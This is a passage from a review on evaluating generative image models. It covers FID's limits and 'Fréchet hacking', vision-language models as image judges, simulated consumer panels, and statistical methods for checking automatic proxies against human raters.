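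FID has remained the standard anyway. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes it as the most popular metric and notes that researchers often use it without examining its limits. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) also lists it among the most widely used metrics. It discusses alternatives including Fréchet distances based on DINOv2 and CMMD, which compares CLIP embeddings without assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution.

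FID also no longer separates the best generators from real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports that ImageNet photographs held out from the reference set score 1.68, while many recent generators score better, below 1.5, although people can still tell their pictures from real ones. The paper proposes a broader score called FDr⁶. For each of six networks, it divides the generated pictures' distance from the reference set by that of the held-out photographs, then averages the six ratios. Real photographs score 1 by definition. The best earlier generator in its comparison scored 3.04, even though its FID was 1.17.

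### Training a generator to lower its own score

Until recently, developers could use FID to choose between generators but not to train one, because every training step would need tens of thousands of pictures for a reliable estimate. Yang and colleagues avoid needing so many at each step by keeping running averages of the embeddings' means and covariances and calculating corrections from only the latest 1,024 pictures. They trained copies of one small generator to reduce Fréchet distances computed with different networks.

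| Networks used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

The generator with the lowest FID did not make the best pictures. Generators trained with newer networks produced better-formed objects, even when their FID was worse than the original generator's. FDr⁶ favours them partly because it includes the networks used in training. CLIP is a fairer check because it was never used in training. The CLIP ratio fell from 23.3 to 9.8 after training with the three-network combination, but only to 21.1 after training with Inception alone.

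In a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the pictures had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this failure Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD*. They left a generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures, solely to lower FID. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. The noise works much like the adversarial perturbations that can fool perceptual metrics, but on a whole set of pictures at once. The problem also arose in ordinary training, where a generator's Inception distance improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while its CLIP distance worsened by 8.5%.

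As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add a network that keeps learning to tell generated pictures from real ones as the generator changes. The generated pictures then scored better on distances computed with networks not used in training, but those distances are also proxies for human judgement.

Optimising a proxy can still produce better pictures. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of nine pictures. In all three families of generator they tested, people preferred the version trained with the three-network combination over the original. But they preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures.

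### Asking a vision-language model for ratings

FID compares sets of images, so it can't measure whether a single picture matches its prompt or has a deformed hand. A developer can ask a vision-language model about these directly. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) had three people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate pictures from 14 generators on four criteria. It correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, then correlated Gemini's ratings with that same average.

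| Criterion | One person with two others | Gemini with two people |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Freedom from visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Gemini did better than a single person on every criterion except defects, such as garbled text and extra limbs, which it also rated too leniently. Beating a single rater is easier than reaching the noise ceiling.

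Of these judgements, whether an image matches its prompt is the easiest to hand over to a network, especially when it consists of specific yes-or-no questions. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), automatic pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). The procedure matters as much as the model. On 117 harder questions, agreement was 68.4% when the model was asked directly and 91.5% when the procedure tied its answer to evidence in the picture. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between Gemini 3 Flash and people over 500 pictures, with weaker agreement where the prompt called for text in the image.

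Models do less well at rating visual quality, partly because their ratings seem to mix quality with attractiveness. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's quality ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's. GPT-5's ratings also correlated at 0.60 with scores from a program that predicts how attractive a picture is, while people's correlated with those scores at only 0.44.

*Lost in Read-out* (2026) found a similar bias in five models that rated photographs. On one dataset, human quality ratings were unrelated to colourfulness (−0.02) and strongly related to sharpness (0.60), but the models gave colour too much weight and sharpness too little. A simple readout from the models' last layer was less biased than their written answers. Some of the error therefore arises when a model turns its internal responses into words, and reading the model differently could reduce it.

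There is less direct evidence on realism. In the closest study, *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), large models' overall ratings matched human preferences about as well as people's did, but the models were much worse than people at spotting incorrect anatomy. A model that does well on overall ratings can therefore still miss the defect a developer most needs to catch.

### Simulated consumers

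Some companies ask a model how customers will react to a logo or an advertisement. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* tested this practice on six published marketing experiments, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Each simulated respondent received an age, a gender and a location, saw one version of the picture, and gave a rating and a reason. Each test had as many simulated respondents as the original experiment had participants, from about 70 to 220.

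The researchers first gave the models no information about the published results. They then repeated the experiments with the original paper's statistics in the prompt. The table lists seven outcomes because one experiment measured two. "Yes" means a statistically significant effect in the same direction as in people.

| Published effect | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with statistics | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini with statistics |
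|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logo that describes the product makes the brand seem more authentic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People choose paler colours for distant events | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A round logo makes a product seem more comfortable | Reversed | No | Yes | Yes |
| An angular logo makes it seem more durable | No | No | No | Yes |
| An asymmetrical logo seems more exciting | No | Yes | No | No |
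| Stronger colour makes a product look bigger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unstable-looking logo makes safety products seem more useful | No | No | No | Yes |

The models correctly reported which logos were rounder or which colours were stronger, but often didn't associate those features with the same qualities as people do. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated sofas with an angular logo as more comfortable, on the grounds that they would offer better support. This reversal was not significant with a different prompt format.

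Supplying the statistics raised GPT-5.4-mini from two outcomes to six and GPT-4o-mini from one to three. With only the original paper's abstract, which gives the direction of the effect but no numbers, GPT-5.4-mini reached four and GPT-4o-mini reached two. Both prompts contain the answer, so these results measure how well a model follows evidence, not whether it can predict a reaction. A company testing a new kind of design would not have these statistics.

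Even the successes can be misleading, because the simulated answers vary far too little. Without extra information, their standard deviation was at most half that of people's answers, and adding the statistics did not fix this. In the GPT-5.4-mini run, all 35 simulated respondents who saw a round logo rated durability 7.

Low variation in a model's ratings can also make a small effect look as strong as the human one. How descriptive a logo was explained 8.2% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's authenticity ratings, close to the 9.1% in the original experiment. But the more descriptive logos raised the model's ratings by only 0.23 points, compared with 1.07 points for people. A manager who relied on the percentage would conclude that the model had reproduced the effect almost perfectly, when its effect was about a fifth the size of the human one.

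The study covers only two small models from one company, and larger ones may do better. The researchers use the published effects as a benchmark, not as established truth, and the evidence for one effect comes from just 69 people. Some of the models' failures to match these effects could therefore be due to errors in the original findings. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a model choose a logo unchecked. Athreya and Malladi found that models and people group colours differently, which is a reason for similar caution with chart designs.

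### Large differences and close calls

Networks are most dependable when the differences in image quality are large. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider a very high FID a reliable sign that training has failed, and they trust the score to track one generator's progress. They also expect it to work for comparing small changes to the same design, because any bias should affect both versions about equally. The score is most likely to mislead when developers compare generators with different designs or training.

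Vision-language models also struggle with pairs of images that people consider about equal. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three models judged which of two generated pictures gave stronger evidence of a particular value. Most people called the pictures about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, but most of the models did so in only five. When people did have a preference, the models agreed in 22 of 30 cases.

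The models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, compared with 54% for people, so a developer who measured only consistency would have trusted the models too much. The models did better when asked only whether a value was present, which suggests replacing some questions about degree with yes-or-no questions.

Ranking several good pictures made from the same prompt is harder still. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), five experts ranked the outputs of eight generators on 200 examples. Their Kendall's $W$ of 0.49 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.36 between two experts. The three vision-language models correlated with the experts at only 0.05 to 0.12. The models' figures use Kendall's $\tau$, which is usually lower than an ordinary rank correlation, but this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

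Better generators make such close calls more common. In the ratings by Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, Gemini's correlation with people on pictures made from text prompts was between 0.70 and 0.81 for nine of the ten generators, but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, the best of them. People also agreed with each other less about GPT-Image-1's pictures, nearly all of which scored close to the maximum, leaving little variation to predict. An evaluator validated on weaker generators may therefore be little help in choosing between the best ones.

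## How to check a proxy before dropping human raters

Before replacing human raters, researchers need to know whether a particular model's answers to a particular question match people's closely enough for their purpose. They can often test this with a few hundred human ratings, provided they decide beforehand what would count as success. They don't have to settle whether networks see as people do.

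### What to decide before collecting ratings

Suppose a company wants a model to check generated pictures for malformed hands. Its plan might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and permitted answers | "Is any visible hand malformed?" Yes, no or cannot tell |
| Images | A random sample of what the generator makes for real users, before any filtering |
| Proxy | One model version, with a fixed prompt and a fixed way of reading its answer |
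| Use of the answers | Rejecting single pictures, estimating the share with bad hands, or ranking generators |
| Human benchmark | How well one trained rater agrees with the others on the same pictures |
| Pass mark | The largest error the company can accept |

Whether a proxy passes can depend on how its agreement with people is measured and which images are used. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no clear definition of which metric "best emulates" people, so the ranking of metrics depends on the measure of agreement. A researcher who chooses that measure after seeing the data can choose one that makes the proxy look good. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one slice of data, such as prompts testing one set of capabilities,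 is not enough for stable conclusions.

Readers need a human benchmark to judge whether a proxy's score is good. *AtelierEval* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between its image judge and experts, compared with 0.83 between one expert and the others. This benchmark is still a single rater's score, which can be well below the noise ceiling. The score expected from guessing also needs checking, since people can sometimes succeed by elimination.

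*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows what planning a comparison in advance can and cannot prevent. The study compared two ways of getting correct pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: training it to score well on an automatic checker, or drawing 16 pictures from the original generator and having a vision-language model pick one. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the vision-language model, the number of pictures and the main comparison, which counted a picture as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it.

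That rule put the trained generator 9.3 percentage points ahead. People who judged pictures for all 398 prompts found a smaller gap, 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. On the pictures from the first check, the gap was about twice as large when measured with a judge similar to the checker used in training, and there was no gap when measured with a judge similar to the picker. The plan kept Bhatnagar from choosing whichever judge gave the preferred answer, but it could not make either judge accurate.

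The plan also included a hand check of 50 pictures that both judges had passed, and all 50 were correct. That check could not have revealed the first judge's main fault: it rejected correct pictures, and did so more often for the original generator than for the trained one. Suppose two generators each get 80 of 100 pictures right, and a checker passes 95% of the correct pictures from one but 85% from the other. The generators will score 76 and 68 even though they are equally accurate. A validation sample therefore needs pictures from every generator being compared, including pictures the proxy rejects.

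### Why a high correlation can hide wrong rankings

The invented figures below give the share of pictures that people and a proxy accept from six generators.

| Generator | People | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 79% |
| B | 82% | 81% |
| C | 80% | 83% |
| D | 60% | 61% |
| E | 40% | 38% |
| F | 20% | 22% |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the columns is 0.99, even though the proxy reverses the order of the three best generators. The large differences between good and bad generators produce nearly all of the correlation. The rank correlation is lower, at 0.77, but with ten generators it would be 0.95 if the proxy reversed the top three and ranked the rest correctly.

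*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), which addresses the same problem in machine translation, recommends counting how many pairs of systems the metric ranks in the same order as people do. In the table, that is 12 of 15 pairs, and all three errors are among the best generators. The study also repeats the count without pairs that people cannot reliably tell apart, because agreement on those may be due to chance. A developer choosing between strong generators should also report agreement separately for the close pairs that people can tell apart.

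The effect also appears in real data. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found that on two datasets, metrics correlated less with human judgments, and sometimes negatively, as the comparison narrowed to the best few systems. On another dataset, several metrics correlated better among the best systems, so a developer can't assume the result either way.

Switching to a second automatic judge is an easy way to test whether a ranking depends on the judge, but it can't replace human raters. When *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making images from several reference pictures, replaced Gemini-3-Pro with GPT-5.4 as its judge, the top three generators stayed on top while some lower ones changed places. Both judges used checklists that Gemini had written, which may have made them agree more.

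### Why a correct average does not validate single answers

A proxy can accept the same share of pictures as people do and still be wrong about half of them. Suppose people and a proxy each accept 70 of 100 pictures, but only 45 pictures are on both lists. The proxy then accepts 25 pictures that people reject and rejects 25 that people accept. If a company used it as a filter, people would reject 36% of the pictures that got through, compared with 30% with no filter.

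A proxy that works for averages therefore needs a separate test before anyone uses it to accept or reject single images, and so does each score it gives. Tongyi Lab's *Beyond Basic Generation* introduces a judge that scores every image on 56 dimensions and reports a rank correlation of 0.92 with experts. That overall correlation cannot establish that all 56 scores are accurate for a single image.

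### Correcting an average with a small rated sample

When the goal is an average, a biased proxy can still be useful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many proxy scores with a few human ratings. Researchers first average the proxy's scores $f$ over a large set of $N$ unrated images. They then have people rate a separate random sample of $n$ images, and add the average difference between the human rating $y$ and the proxy's score:

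$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr).$$

The second term estimates the proxy's bias and removes it. The 95% interval around the result is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_{y-f}$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $\sigma_f$ that of the proxy's scores.

As an invented example, suppose people mark each picture as acceptable (1) or not (0), and the proxy gives a number between 0 and 1. The proxy averages 0.70 on 10,000 pictures. On 200 rated pictures, the human answer is on average 0.06 lower than the proxy's score. The corrected estimate is $0.70 - 0.06 = 0.64$. With standard deviations of 0.4 for the differences and 0.3 for the proxy's scores, the interval is

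$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{200} + \frac{0.09}{10{,}000}} \approx \pm\,0.056.$$

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0.70 | ± 0.006 |
| 200 human ratings alone | 0.64 | ± 0.067 |
| Both combined | 0.64 | ± 0.056 |

The proxy alone looks about ten times as precise as the other methods, but its interval excludes 0.64. The interval is narrow because the proxy scored so many pictures, and it doesn't account for the proxy's bias. Scoring a million more pictures would hardly improve the combined estimate, because nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the 200 pictures that people rated.

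The proxy saves only about 30% of the rating work here, since ratings alone would need about 285 pictures to reach ± 0.056. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive a rule for comparing two systems on the same inputs. The share of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings, and one of 0.9 saves about 81%.

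Proxies may save the fewest human labels where developers most want to save them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of trusted labels by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

The method makes no assumptions about how the proxy works, but the rated pictures must come from the same population as the unrated ones, so researchers can't rate only the easy or interesting cases. They also can't train or tune the proxy on the pictures they use for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a version for researchers who have only one small set of ratings for both training the proxy and making the correction.

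A poor proxy can also make the basic estimate less precise than the ratings alone. If the proxy's scores in the example were unrelated to the human answers, the interval would widen to about ± 0.079. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the proxy less weight when its predictions are poor.

Every version of this check still needs some human ratings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why more automatic comparisons can't replace them. If a judge favors longer answers, its votes alone can't show whether an answer won because it was longer or because it was better. Among the 15 language models the paper tested, this bias was strong in cheap judges and absent in the most capable ones. A few trusted labels are enough to check a given judge on a given task.

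### Comparing the proxy with a held-out person

For single answers, researchers can check whether the proxy agrees with a group of people about as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The researchers leave out one person at a time and compare both that person's answers and the proxy's with the answers of everyone else.

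For each item, the proxy scores a point if it agrees with the others at least as well as the held-out person does. The person scores a point if the reverse is true, so both score when they tie. If $\rho_f$ and $\rho_h$ are the shares of items on which the proxy and the person score, the proxy wins against that person if the data show that

$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the proxy is than human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The proxy passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it wins against at least half of the raters.

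Suppose the proxy and one rater tie on 70 of 100 pictures, the proxy does better on 12, and the rater does better on 18. The proxy then does at least as well as the rater on 82 pictures ($\rho_f = 0.82$), and the rater does at least as well as the proxy on 88 ($\rho_h = 0.88$). The proxy passes with an allowance of 0.2 ($p \approx 0.006$) but not with an allowance of 0.1 ($p \approx 0.23$). A pass therefore means only that the proxy is not much worse than a person. Because the result depends on the allowance, researchers should choose it before they see the data.

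The test also depends on the raters. It is easier to pass when they are careless, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the raters agree. When one answer is much more common than the others, a proxy can also pass by usually giving that answer. In a dataset of text summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small language model, passed on consistency because it also gave the top score very often, even though its ratings over the whole dataset hardly correlated with people's (0.12). A proxy for rare defects could likewise pass by almost never reporting one.

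A proxy needs a separate test for each question it will answer. For photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When Calderon and colleagues combined the features, Gemini 1.5 Pro still won against all six raters, so the overall result hid its weakness in judging shape.

The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly draws three human answers per item, swaps one for the model's answer, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed.

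One image dataset also had trusted labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend human agreement of at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement was only 0.12 on T2I-DPO, a set of preferences between generated images.

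### When a validation expires

A proxy can become unreliable without changing, because the image generators it judges change. *GenEval* (2023) uses an object detector to check whether generated pictures contain what the prompt requested, and its developers validated it with 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that it had matched human judgement well at its release but was off by as much as 17.7% for newer generators. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected, and it judged 190 of them correct. This does not measure GenEval's overall accuracy, because GPT-5.5 is itself a proxy and looked only at rejected pictures, but it is consistent with the *GenEval 2* finding.

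If the images come from a new generator or show new subjects, people have to rate some of them. If only the proxy has changed, the team can run the new version on the same pictures and compare its results with the old ratings. This takes little work and is worth doing for every update, since Claude Opus 4.7 matched people's errors on silhouettes much less closely than Opus 4.6 had.

Optimising a system against the proxy changes which images appear, so its output needs new human ratings even if the proxy and the prompts stay the same. Picking the best of several images is a mild form of optimisation. In Bhatnagar's study, the judge that resembled the picker accepted more of the picker's mistakes, so an automatic judge that resembles the picker is a poor substitute for new ratings.

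Regular small samples can catch only some of this drift. With 200 ratings per sample and the spread in the earlier example, the difference between two estimates of the proxy's bias is uncertain by about ±0.08. Detecting a smaller change requires more ratings.

### Results that would change each view

The same methods could test the three views about pretrained networks against each other. Researchers could compare a pretrained network and a copy trained further on human judgements with new raters, using a type of judgement that neither network was trained to make. The images should include ordinary pictures, pictures altered in one feature at a time, and pictures optimised to score well.

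The case for trusting unmodified networks would be much stronger if the original network passed the annotator test and correctly ranked close competitors on new kinds of images. Repeated failures would count heavily against it only on questions where people agree well, because when people barely agree, there is little for any proxy to predict.

Critics expect a proxy that agrees with human raters on ordinary pictures to stop agreeing once features vary separately. A sharp rise in the proxy's errors on the altered and optimised pictures would support them. If the errors stayed just as small, critics could still argue that the network works differently from human vision, but the difference would matter little for that judgement.

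The case for training a network on human judgements depends on whether the trained copy beats the original on a kind of judgement it wasn't trained on. If it improved only on judgements like those in its training, the result would be a specialised metric, not a general stand-in for viewers. The case would be weaker still if a newer network did equally well without any human judgements. A fair comparison should also include the cost of collecting the training ratings, because researchers could have used them to correct the original network's averages instead.
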